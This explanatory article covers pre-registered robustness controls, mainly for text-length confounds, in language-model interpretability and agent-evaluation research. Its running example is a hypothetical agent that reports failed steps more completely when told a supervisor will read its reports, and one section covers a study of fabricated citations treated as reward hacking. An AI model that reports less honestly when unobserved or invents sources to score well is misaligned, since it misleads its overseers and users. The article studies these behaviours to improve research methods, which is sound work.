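# Pre-registered robustness controls in interpretability and agent-evaluation research

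## Headline claims, robustness controls and pre-registration

A robustness control is an extra analysis or experiment that tests whether an effect persists when researchers remove a rival explanation for it. Pre-registration is a time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, design and planned analysis, made before researchers see the results. Some researchers who study large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue it) now combine the two by recording, before a run, which rival explanations they will test and how. They do this in work on the internals of these models and on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software.

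In a hypothetical study, a team builds an agent that processes travel expenses and writes a short report after each job. Some steps fail because a receipt does not load or a payment bounces. The team wants to know whether the agent reports these failures more often when its instructions contain the sentence "A supervisor will read this report". It runs the same 2,000 jobs with and without the sentence, and a second language model marks whether each report mentions every failed step. The rate is 52% without the sentence and 70% with it, a raw effect of 18 percentage points. The team drafts an abstract claiming that oversight makes AI agents more honest.

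A colleague then notices that the reports average 180 words with the supervisor sentence and 110 without it. A longer report has more room to mention a failed step, so the team runs the jobs a third time, replacing the supervisor sentence with a request for about 180 words. The rate is now 64%, so the request for length alone produces 12 of the 18 points. The team can defend the claim that the supervisor sentence adds 6 points between reports of equal length.

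The sentence in the draft abstract is the headline claim, the main finding that a paper states in its title or abstract. Report length is a confound, a variable that differs between the compared conditions and could produce the effect by itself. The third run is the robustness control. It began as a post hoc idea because the colleague thought of it only after seeing the first results. Researchers choose a post hoc analysis after results are in, whereas for a confirmatory analysis they state the hypothesis and fix the method for testing it beforehand. An exploratory analysis searches the data for patterns that might become hypotheses.

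*A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* points out that these labels combine two questions: whether researchers planned an analysis, and whether it tests a hypothesis or generates one. A team can plan an exploratory search months ahead, or test an old hypothesis without having planned to. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) discusses an awkward case in which a researcher sees a result and then finds a published hypothesis that predicts it. The hypothesis is older than the data, but the researcher decided to test it only after seeing the result. The only question a time-stamped record can settle is when the researcher made that decision.

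### What the two fields measure

Interpretability researchers measure what happens inside a model. A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates the list layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token's position to another. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, audited methods that trace social bias to individual heads in two models, one of which, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, has 784 heads. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call each direction a feature and name it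 after the text that activates it. To test for causation rather than correlation, they intervene on the model. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes a component, often by setting its output to zero. A direction that predicts a property may not reliably control it. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that empathy could be decoded from certain directions, but intervening on them only partly shifted automated empathy scores.

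Agent evaluations measure behaviour, and their scores depend on the model, the scaffold, the task's instructions and materials, and the scorer. The scaffold is the software around the model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines answers. The scorer is the code, model or person that turns an output into a score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored evaluations. One of the scaffolds, map-reduce, divides a question among several calls to the model and combines the answers in a final call. When a score drops in such a system, the model may have behaved worse, the scaffold may have altered the question, or the scorer may have misread a new style of answer. Most controls in agent research try to distinguish between these explanations.

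### Four outcomes of a control

A claim survives a robustness control when the effect stays about as large. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small language models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. The error message was longer than the neutral message it was compared with, so length was a rival explanation. The researchers therefore padded the neutral message to the same number of tokens. The part of the effect they attribute to surface form was 14.50 against the short neutral message and 16.64 against the padded one, so length cannot account for it.

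A weaker way to argue that a claim survives is to look for a confound and fail to find it. *MemeEconomy* (2026) reports that agents acknowledge risks less explicitly under a "desperation" prompt. It also checked whether the agents had simply written less, and found no significant difference in length across five models (p = 0.295). This does not prove that the lengths are equal, but the largest shift in any model was an increase of 33 characters, and the confound would have to be a decrease.

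Robustness controls often shrink the headline claim. In *Detection != Reliable Control*, ablating one direction in Gemma, an open model from Google, lowered the empathy scores that a judge model gave to its answers. The ablation also cut the answers from about 100 words to 66, and the judge favored longer answers. Most of the drop in the judge's scores disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length and compared answers to the same prompt. They base their claim on a separate classifier that does not reward length and still showed a drop. Sometimes no clear effect remains after controls. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026), which covers 124,000 reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR, first found that reviewers had begun to penalize complex vocabulary, with a coefficient of −0.030. With controls, the coefficient was +0.006 (p = 0.63), and the researchers withdrew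 the finding.

In other cases, the measured result holds but its interpretation changes. Gringras found that map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. The drop is real, but it largely reflects question format rather than delegation, because the software removed the multiple-choice options from most of the partial calls and the model had to answer an open question instead of the benchmark's closed one. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a similar case involving answer length. Training in response style had opened a gap in how often a detector found disclosures in the model's answers, and the researchers could reproduce most of the gap by assigning answer lengths in the prompt. This shows that length is sufficient to produce most of the gap, but the researchers don't claim that the training worked through length,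 and other routes remain possible.

A second control can also overturn the result of a first, as happened in Alam's audit. The audited methods score each attention head by its contribution to unfair answers and to fair ones. Unfair answers, which commit to a social group, tend to be short, and refusals to choose tend to be long. Alam therefore built a second map of the heads from answer length alone. The two maps correlated at −0.950 in Qwen, which suggested that the supposed bias heads were really length heads. Alam then put the same questions to the model under four prompts, one of which demanded long answers and another short ones. With all answers pooled, the heads' score correlated with length at −0.758. Within a single prompt, that correlation ranged from −0.679 to +0.224, while the correlation with the unfair label stayed positive under all four. The pooled correlation with length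 had come from differences between the prompts, whose average answer lengths varied by a factor of about 38.

That result did not restore support for the bias interpretation. Under the short-answer prompt, the label "unfair" and the mention of a protected group agreed in 59 of 60 answers, so no analysis of those answers could distinguish them.

### Registered, frozen or added later

An AI experiment can be run in many defensible ways, so a team that chooses its control after seeing results can pick a version that supports its claim. Readers therefore need to know when the control was chosen. Gringras registered the main scaffold study on the Open Science Framework, a public website that time-stamps research plans. The results raised the suspicion that question format was responsible for them, so Gringras designed a further experiment of 4,400 evaluations to examine this. Gringras calls this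 experiment "pre-data frozen" and labels it exploratory. The description is fair, because Gringras fixed the design before collecting the new data but created it in response to the earlier results.

A plan frozen in private is harder for readers to verify. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) froze the plan for its third study in its own repository and published a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan matches the frozen one. They have to take the team's word for the date of the freeze, as the paper acknowledges, because no outside party stamped it. Alam likewise reports four predictions made before the run with the four prompts. The two about length held, and the two about the fairness label failed. Publishing the failures makes the account more credible, but it does not replace a dated record.

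*Feedback That Backfires*, *MemeEconomy* and *Detection != Reliable Control* cite no dated plan where they describe their length checks, so it is safer to treat these controls as post hoc. This matters more when a claim passes a control than when it fails. Researchers have little reason to seek out a late control that damages their own finding, but one that the finding passes might be one of several they tried.

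A pre-registered measure can still be flawed. *HiPACE* (2026) studies feature absorption, in which a specific feature of a sparse autoencoder takes over cases that a more general one should cover. Its registered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, opposite to the predicted ordering. After seeing this result, the researchers traced it to a confound, since the measure depended on the number of features in a family. Because the measure was registered, they still reported it as a failed prediction and ran their confirmatory test on a separate dataset that they had frozen.

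### From clinical trials to machine learning

Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s, mainly to help recruit participants, as Søgaard and colleagues recount. Selective reporting later gave registries a second purpose. *Prevalence of primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* cites a study of trials that two Danish ethics committees approved in 1994–1995. Researchers had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome in 62% of the trials studied. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in *Clinical Trial Registration* that its 11 member journals would consider trials that began enrolment after 1 July 2005 only if the investigators had registered them by the time the first patient enrolled. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, held 13,153 trials before the policy, 22,714 a month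 after it took effect and more than 40,000 within two years, according to *Evidence of selective reporting bias in hematology journals*.

The editors asked for the hypothesis, outcomes, eligibility criteria and target number of subjects, but not for an analysis plan. Pre-registration in psychology came to include one, and *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* also lists a duty to report every planned analysis.

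In the mid-1970s the parapsychologist Martin Johnson introduced an early form of pre-registration by having the *European Journal of Parapsychology* review study plans before data collection, as Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) describe in *Registered reports*. Mainstream psychology followed decades later, after well-known findings had failed to replicate. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) cites a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. Proposals for pre-registration in psychology also appeared in 2012. In 2013 the journal *Cortex* introduced registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan and the journal commits to publishing whatever the study finds. By 2018, *The preregistration revolution* (Nosek,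 Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) presented pre-registration as a way to separate predictions from "postdictions", hypotheses derived from data researchers have already seen.

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP) and found only four that mentioned pre-registration, two of which shared their own plans. They drafted pre-registration questions for the field's usual kinds of study, covering hypotheses, variables, parameter settings, data splits and analysis. They also urged NLP journals to offer registered reports.

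Søgaard and colleagues replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, one of whom raises a practical problem. A clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registration, just before the first patient receives treatment, but NLP researchers mostly reuse existing datasets. If registration had to precede data collection, each dataset could support only one registered study.

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, proposed a procedure that works with existing data. Researchers fill in one form before they train any model, stating the question, the outcome, the metrics and the baselines. They fill in a second form before they open the test data, describing the finished model and any change of plan. To show why this matters, the paper cites work on predicting how widely a social-media post will spread. Models can approach 100% accuracy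 at predicting whether a post will get at least 10 re-posts, because few posts get that many, but they explain about 35% of the variance in the number of re-posts. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first result.

Six doctoral students tried the pre-registration forms on a survey dataset about teenage depression. One student registered a method for filling in missing values and later came to prefer another, but kept to the registered one. But when the researchers asked the students what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described going back to the test data, which the procedure is meant to prevent. In 2026, Gringras still described pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

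## Fixing a control and its decision rule in advance

A researcher can rerun an experiment on an AI agent with different wording in seconds for a few cents, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit and pay another group of people. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that this low cost is a problem because such experiments also leave so many choices open. Benchmark tests are cheap to rerun too, but they have fixed questions and a standard metric. In a behavioural experiment on an agent, the researcher usually writes the prompts specifically for that experiment and has no held-out test set to check the result against.

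Vaccaro lists 31 such choices, including the model version, the temperature (which controls how random the output is), the tools the agent can use, the retry policy, the treatment of refusals and the statistical test. Some are easy to overlook. For instance, a larger token budget in one condition may give the agent more room to reason. Published papers don't show most of these choices. Researchers can report results from GPT-4 without mentioning that they also tried Claude and Gemini.

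To show how much the choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, a bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their next estimate towards it. The test combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. Each of the 2,430 resulting specifications yielded an anchoring index, which is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far as the anchors do. Studies of people typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. The language models' values ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

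Together these values form a specification curve, the set of results from every defensible version of an analysis. Researchers usually plot them from smallest to largest to show how many fall on each side of zero and which choices go with the extremes. An ordinary paper reports one or a few points on the curve. With this curve, a researcher could pick three models from different families that all show anchoring and present them as a robustness check, creating what Vaccaro calls an "illusion of robustness".

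The curve probably exaggerates how arbitrary a typical result is. The outlier rule is an analyst's choice and shouldn't change the conclusion, but one model may really anchor more than another. Each specification also uses only one of the five questions, and averaging over all five would narrow the spread. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models anchor, but it does show that defensible designs can lead to opposite conclusions. A team can plan a specification curve as a robustness control by registering the models, prompts and settings together with a rule for combining the results, such as a pooled estimate or the worst case.

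### What goes into a registration

Suppose the team with the expense-report agent had registered its length control before running anything. It would first specify the model. "GPT-4" is too vague, because providers change what they serve under a name, so Vaccaro asks for the exact version (gpt-4-0125-preview, for example) and the date of access. For a model with downloadable weights, the team would instead record a hash of the files and any quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory). It would then add the temperature, token limit, timeout and number of retries. It would also copy in every prompt word for word, including the supervisor sentence and the request for about 180 words, since small changes in format can shift a model's behaviour. It would record the same details for the second model, which marks the reports.

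The pre-registration then states how many wordings the team tried in pilots, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. There is nothing wrong with settling on the fifteenth wording, but the team may have chosen it because it produced the expected pattern.

The team then names a primary outcome, here the share of reports that mention every failed step, and decides how to handle refusals and unreadable reports. It could reasonably drop them, retry them or count them as failures, but the rate may differ depending on which it chooses.

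A robustness control needs to be registered in as much detail as the main comparison. If a team plans to repeat the experiment with five wordings or on three models, it lists them all beforehand and reports them all afterwards. As Vaccaro points out, three results from three registered models are much better evidence than three favourable results out of six.

The decision rule states what the team will conclude from each possible result, and the stopping rule states when it will stop collecting data. Without a stopping rule, the team could keep adding jobs until the difference became significant. A plan can still allow changes based on early results if it specifies them in advance. In an example from Vaccaro, researchers add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20% and switch to harder items if it exceeds 90%.

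Finally, the team deposits the plan with an outside registry that dates it, and publishes hashes of the test items and the code. It also declares that data collection has not begun. Readers can rarely verify that declaration when a full run takes an afternoon, unless the plan concerns a model that nobody outside its developer can use yet. Any later change goes into a dated amendment, which should also record what the team knew when it made the change.

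### Vaccaro's template and PREP-Eval

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a broader protocol that covers an evaluation project from its goals to its final report. They modelled its six phases on CRISP-DM, a standard data-mining procedure from the late 1990s. Evaluators register at the end of the third phase, once they have settled the goals, methods and project plan. At the end of the sixth, they file a report that explains every deviation.

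| | Template by Vaccaro | Protocol by Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Behavioural experiments with AI agents | AI evaluations of most kinds, especially by small and medium-sized teams |
| Pilots | Before registration, with their history disclosed | After registration, with any changes documented |
| Criterion for success | A test with a threshold or minimum effect | A target for the metric and its uncertainty |
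| Place of registration | A public platform | A time-stamped repository, public or private |

The timing of pilots matters most for robustness controls. If a team runs pilots before registration, readers depend on it to disclose how much it tried. If it runs them after registration, readers can compare the final design with the original plan, but the two may differ. Carro and colleagues also let evaluators explore the full data and adjust the analysis plan before running the planned analysis. A length adjustment chosen at that stage would be post hoc, even though the final report would disclose it.

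Neither proposal has much of a track record. Carro and colleagues work through six examples. Five apply the protocol to existing studies and one is hypothetical, so the examples cannot show whether teams that use the protocol reach different conclusions. Carro and colleagues advise against using it for exploratory work, very short timelines and routine tests with agreed methods.

### A registered length control: fake citations

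Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows what happens to such a plan over several months of work. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. A model rewarded in training for answers that look well sourced might learn to invent sources, because a fake citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who does not check it.

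Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 checkpoints, which are model versions saved at different stages of training. Three were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other nine had also been post-trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated fabrication rate in post-trained models rose from 34.18% to 73.70%. In base models it fell from 9.04% to 0.77%, largely because they stopped citing anything.

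Length is a rival explanation here, as it was with the expense reports, so the registered design included a prompt that asked for a "thorough, well-developed answer of at least three substantive paragraphs" and did not mention sources. The control, applied only to post-trained models, subtracts the fabrication rate under this prompt from the rate under the citation prompt.

The registration specified how to interpret two of the three possible outcomes. A difference of +5 percentage points or more would support the claim that models respond to the request for citations in particular. A difference of less than 5 points in either direction would leave that claim unresolved. The plan did not cover a difference of −5 points or lower, which would mean that the request for length produced more fake citations than the request for citations.

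An exploratory pilot on a single closed model then found that, compared with the bare question, the length prompt multiplied the odds of fabrication by 6.25 and the citation prompt by only 2.79. After the pilot, the most likely result of the main study was the one that had no assigned interpretation.

Naboulsi drafted an amendment to fill the gap, but under the draft no possible result could count against the reward-hacking claim. A positive difference would confirm it, a difference near zero would leave it open until more data arrived, and a negative difference would be treated as evidence of a broader kind of reward hacking. Two adversarial reviews of the draft identified the problem. In the final version, dated 15 June 2026, a difference of −5 or lower counts against the citation-specific claim, and a difference near zero means the study does not support it.

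The amendment also had to specify how to calculate the difference. On the pilot data, the difference was about −2.0 points when computed from the statistical model and about −7.0 as a raw gap, so the same data fell under different readings depending on the method. Naboulsi chose the figure from the statistical model. Under the amendment, a result is also labeled ambiguous if it lies within 2 points of a boundary and its confidence interval crosses that boundary. This rule came after a pilot on another model but before any results on this comparison in the main study.

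The main study reversed the pilot's result. Under the scoring procedure registered at the time, the citation prompt produced 12.64 points more fabrication than the length prompt (95% confidence interval 10.75 to 14.53). After a correction to the scorer, the difference was 28.35 points, and both figures are far above +5.

The correction followed from another rule in the plan. A language model with web search judged only the citations that database lookups had failed to confirm, and Naboulsi had promised an amendment if more than 8% of the confirmed ones were wrong. In a blind check, 8 of 20 were fabricated. The model then checked 6,852 confirmed citations and judged 1,836 of them fabricated. These errors threatened the length control because they could have changed the scores of 26.4% of answers under the citation prompt but only 14.6% under the length prompt. Naboulsi recorded the correction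 before fitting the registered models and reports results with and without it. The direction of the result is the same either way, but the 28-point figure depends on the correction. It also depends on the model's accuracy as a judge. Naboulsi, the only human annotator, checked 60 of its "fabricated" verdicts by hand and found 48 correct.

The length control does not rule out other explanations. Post-trained models may simply obey a request for sources even when they have none, and Naboulsi concedes that the design cannot separate this from reward hacking. The number of citations also matters, since each additional citation gives the answer another chance to count as fabricated. In a later analysis with 15 checkpoints, the citation prompt raised the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced that ratio to 2.28.

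### A registered control that was too loose

In another of the four registered experiments, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. The model preferred the post-trained answer to the base model's answer in 85.78% of pairs. The registered control kept only pairs whose citation counts differed by at most one, and the model still preferred the post-trained answer in 78.76% of them. But the base models averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the fully trained ones 1.31, so the control kept pairs with the most common difference, no citation versus one.

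In a check labelled as post hoc, Naboulsi kept only pairs with equal counts, and the preference dropped to 51.55%. But 856 of the 904 remaining pairs were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. In the other 48, the preference model chose the post-trained answer 38 times. Quantity clearly explains much of the preference, but 48 pairs are too few to rule out a contribution from appearance.

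### Fourteen dated amendments

Naboulsi lists 14 amendments, each with its date and the evidence available when it was written. Many are technical, such as a new way of encoding requests. The most consequential, from 6 September, concerns the number of models. The plan named 23 checkpoints, but the study had run 12, and nobody had recorded the cut. Naboulsi noticed it only after the main analysis had failed to confirm a central prediction, that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about obscure but real sources. Using 12 checkpoints lowered the study's chance of detecting an effect of the expected size (its power) from the registered 97.5% to 73.0%.

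Collecting more data after a null result gives researchers a second chance to find the predicted effect, so the stopping rule matters. Naboulsi committed to adding three specific checkpoints from the registered list, chosen to raise power above the plan's 80% threshold, and to stopping there whatever the estimate was. Power rose to 83.0%, and the predicted effect still did not appear. However, one of the additions, a fourth base model, fabricated more when asked for citations (71.7%, up from 47.8%), so Naboulsi no longer claims that asking for citations lowers fabrication in base models generally.

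The same prediction exposed a flaw in the plan. For each experiment, Naboulsi had registered a title to use if the result was null. This experiment's null title applied only if fabrication on obscure sources rose by less than 10 points from base to final models. It rose by 51.9 points, so the title did not apply, even though the more specific prediction had failed. The published title makes no claim about that prediction, and the abstract reports the failure.

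Naboulsi filed the original plan on 27 May, before generating any of the answers, and an outside registry recorded the date. The public code starts with a fresh history to keep most of the questions out of future training data, so readers have to request the development version to verify the hash of the original code.

### Controls on a probe of internal states

Naboulsi also registered a test of whether a model's activations differ between fake and real citations. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen fake citation as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The registered main target was a 70-billion-parameter model, but Naboulsi lacked the budget and hardware for it and used a compressed 8-billion-parameter model instead, so the hypothesis about the larger model remains untested.

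The primary probe, trained to separate true from false statements on general topics, scored 0.947 on new statements of the same kind but only 0.434 on the model's own citations. When Naboulsi refitted it 20 times with shuffled labels, the scores ranged from 0.398 to 0.625, so 0.434 is indistinguishable from noise. The registration had already specified that this outcome should be interpreted as a failure to transfer from one task to the other, not as evidence that the activations contain no signal about fabrication.

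A second probe, trained directly on citations and tested on citations from different questions, scored 0.886. A registered rule made this the headline estimate because it beat the first probe's score by more than 0.10. Readers should consider that this rule, though planned in advance, gave the hypothesis two ways to succeed. The plan also required a score of at least 0.70, so the hypothesis could still have failed.

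Models may invent more citations when a question is hard, so a probe trained to detect fabricated citations may be detecting difficulty instead. Naboulsi therefore pre-registered a requirement that the fabrication probe beat a probe trained to predict difficulty. On questions with obscure sources or no valid source at all, the fabrication probe scored 0.895 and the difficulty probe scored 0.530.

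That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure of difficulty was crude and easy to beat. It counted how often a base model cited anything in four attempts at the question, which allows only five values. Used directly, without a probe, it scored 0.572 on the same citations. A better measure might predict fabrication more closely. Naboulsi also registered the guardrail and its measure in advance but wrote the code a day after obtaining the 0.886, though before running the guardrail itself, which complicates the control's status as pre-registered. The code scored the difficulty probe in whichever direction gave the higher value, a choice that worked against the fabrication claim.

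### A decision rule for a length control

The hypothetical team with the expense-report agent could avoid most of these problems with a short table. The team's control is the share of complete reports under the supervisor sentence minus the share under the request for about 180 words. The team decides that a difference of less than 2 percentage points does not matter in practice. It registers the following readings of the 95% confidence interval for the difference. The first row takes priority over the others.

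| Result | Reading | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|
| Average report lengths differ by more than 10% | The control failed to equalise length | The team does not claim an effect beyond length |
| The whole interval lies above +2 | The supervisor sentence adds something that a request for length does not | The team keeps the claim and reports the controlled figure |
| The whole interval lies between −2 and +2 | A request for length works about as well | The team withdraws the claim |
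| The whole interval lies below −2 | A request for length works better | The team withdraws the claim and reports the reversal |
| The interval includes −2 or +2 | Inconclusive | The team reports the raw difference and states that length may explain it |

Every possible interval falls into exactly one row, and an inconclusive result does not count as support. The team should also check that its sample is large enough to reach each row. With 2,000 jobs per prompt and rates near those in the example, the interval extends about 2.9 points on either side of the estimate, if the jobs are independent. It could never fit between −2 and +2, so even a control that eliminated the effect would come out as inconclusive. With 8,000 jobs per prompt, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points, so the team registers that number, with no extension. If the rates again came out at 70% and 64%, the interval would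 run from about 4.5 to 7.5, and the team could keep its claim but reduce it from 18 points to 6.

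## Separating an effect from text length

The team with the expense-report agent measured the influence of length by running a third prompt. Researchers who work with finished texts cannot do that, so they usually estimate it with a regression, which treats the outcome as a sum of parts:

outcome = a + b × treatment + g × length + error

Here treatment is 1 for texts from the condition under study and 0 for the others, and a is a constant. The coefficient b is the effect of the treatment between texts of equal length, and g is the change in the outcome for each extra token. If the errors average zero in both groups, the mean outcome is a + b + g × (mean length) for the treated texts and a + g × (mean length) for the untreated ones. Subtracting one from the other gives

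raw difference = b + g × d

where d is the difference in mean length. Suppose the treated texts score 10 points higher and are 50 tokens longer on average, and each token is worth 0.16 points. Length then accounts for 0.16 × 50 = 8 points, which leaves 2 for the treatment.

The answer depends heavily on g. If g were 0.12 points per token, 4 points would remain, and at 0.20 none would. The regression estimates g by comparing longer and shorter texts within the same condition, and any error in that estimate carries over to b, multiplied by d. The formula also assumes that each extra token has the same effect. Fifty extra tokens probably matter more in a 30-token answer than in a 500-token one, so researchers often use the logarithm of length instead. The expense-report team avoided both problems by asking for longer reports and measuring g × d directly, as a rise of 12 points.

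### When adjustment misleads

The treatment itself often causes the difference in length. If the supervisor sentence leads the agent to write more, length is a mediator, a step on the path from the treatment to the outcome. The raw difference is then the total effect of adding the sentence, and b is the part that does not pass through length. The total is enough for a company that only wants to hear about failed payments, but a researcher who claims that oversight makes agents more honest needs b. The regression returns the same numbers whether length is a mediator or a confound, so researchers have to decide which it is on other grounds.

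Even b can be wrong if something else affects both length and the outcome. Suppose jobs with many failed steps lead to long reports that still miss one of the failures. Within each condition, long reports would then look less complete than they would if all jobs were equally hard. The regression would underestimate g, subtract too little and leave b too large. Adding the number of failed steps to the regression would help, but the team would first have to recognize that it matters.

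Another problem is collinearity, a strong correlation between explanatory variables. If almost all treated texts are long and almost all untreated ones are short, few texts help separate the effect of treatment from that of length. Other things being equal, the standard error of b grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between treatment and length. At r = 0.5 the factor is 1.15, and at r = 0.95 it is 3.2. The estimate may still look precise if the sample is large, but it then depends on a few unusual texts and on the assumption that the outcome changes linearly with length.

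The regression needs variation in length. If every treated text is 12 characters longer than its untreated counterpart, no calculation on those texts can show how much the extra 12 characters affect the result.

Researchers have four main ways to deal with length, each with its own weak point.

| Control | What researchers do | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Regression or matching | Compare texts of equal length in data they already have | Both conditions include long and short texts, and nothing hidden drives both length and the outcome |
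| Placebo | Swap each text for an unrelated one of the same length and repeat the analysis | Texts of the same length are otherwise interchangeable |
| Padding | Add neutral words to the shorter version | The added words have no effect except through length |
| Intervention | Instruct the model to write more or less | The instruction changes only length |

### Regression and matching

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied a length regression to AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo judged a model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model, and the score was the model's win rate. The judge favored long answers. When the researchers asked the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%.

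Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. The range of the baseline's win rate narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). They added the control post hoc, after use of the leaderboard had shown that developers could exploit the length bias.

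They also describe how a developer could cheat the correction by cutting off the model's answers to questions it handles badly. Bad answers would then always be short, so the regression would attribute their low scores to length, and the corrected win rate would rise. To prevent this, the researchers slightly constrained the length coefficient so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction is reliable only if each model has produced both long and short answers, which the benchmark did not check, and suggests prompting for the missing lengths.

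*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) applies both regression and matching to the same data. Language models wrote clinical vignettes, which are short patient descriptions used in training and research, about 500 invented patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. One prompt gave only basic details such as age, occupation and type of trauma. The full prompt also included statements from the patient and a diagram of the psychological processes that keep the disorder going. A language model then judged whether each vignette contained the components of the underlying theory.

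Vignettes from the full prompt averaged 753 words and those from the basic prompt 682, so length could have contributed to the difference in scores. The researchers added the logarithm of the word count to a regression on 15,000 vignettes. The effects below are percentage-point differences in how often the judge found a component.

| Component | Effect | Effect after adjusting for length | Share kept |
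|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coping strategies | 42.9 | 39.6 | 92.4% |
| Negative appraisals | 33.2 | 31.1 | 93.7% |
| Trauma memory | 17.6 | 11.9 | 67.6% |
| Sense of current threat | 7.3 | 2.5 | 34.9% |

They also matched vignettes about the same patient by length, which gave 4,935 pairs with a median difference of 16 words. Matching brings d close to zero, so researchers do not need to estimate g or assume a straight line. The effects on coping strategies and appraisals remained substantial, at 0.72 and 0.53 standard deviations of the paired differences, but the effect on threat fell from 0.27 to 0.03. A weakness of this method is that many of the closest pairs must have come from two different models, because each model wrote only one vignette per patient and prompt.

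Oren and colleagues interpret the result for threat as mediation: if the diagram includes a sense of threat, the model describes it, which makes the text longer. This is plausible, but neither method can confirm it. The table also suggests a less specific explanation. Length accounted for 4.8 points of the effect on threat and 5.7 points of the effect on trauma memory. Threat lost a larger share because its initial effect was small. Padding the basic vignettes with neutral detail would help distinguish these explanations.

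The small effect may also be due to a problem with the judge. Two clinicians rated a subset of 330 vignettes and found a sense of threat in 86% of those from the full prompt and 19% of those from the basic one. Their ratings agreed poorly with the judge's on this component. A difference of about 70 words is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Oren and colleagues present the length checks as a sensitivity analysis, so it is safest to treat them as post hoc.

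### Placebo texts of the same length

In August 2026, Fengming Liu posted a paper claiming that conservative Reddit users began writing more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while progressive users did not. The paper used about six million comments from 2019 to 2025 on two political forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Liu withdrew the finding that November in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

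The original analysis converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its content, by averaging a language model's activations over the comment's tokens. It then measured how closely the embeddings from each group and month pointed in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. But averaging over more tokens cancels out much of what distinguishes each comment, so long comments have similar embeddings whatever they are about. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, demonstrated this by cutting the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. The mean similarity was 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150, a difference eight times as large as the change that the original paper attributed to the period after ChatGPT.

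Comments by right-wing users in r/AskConservatives shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then levelled off. Their measured similarity also fell and then levelled off. The statistical model fitted a straight line to the similarity scores from before December 2022 and extended it. Because similarity had stopped falling, the later scores lay above the line, which looked like a sudden convergence.

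Liu and Shu used a placebo test to measure how much of their result could come from text length alone. They replaced each comment in a sample of 915,225 with a random comment of about the same length, drawn from any group and any month, and repeated the analysis. The placebo data preserve the lengths in each group and month but not the topics, politics, dates or authors. Across 50 repetitions, the placebo series for right-wing users correlated with the real one at 0.97. In the real sample, right-wing users had converged 0.0089 more than left-wing users. The placebo produced 81% of that difference (0.0072), and the difference was statistically significant in 58% of the repetitions.

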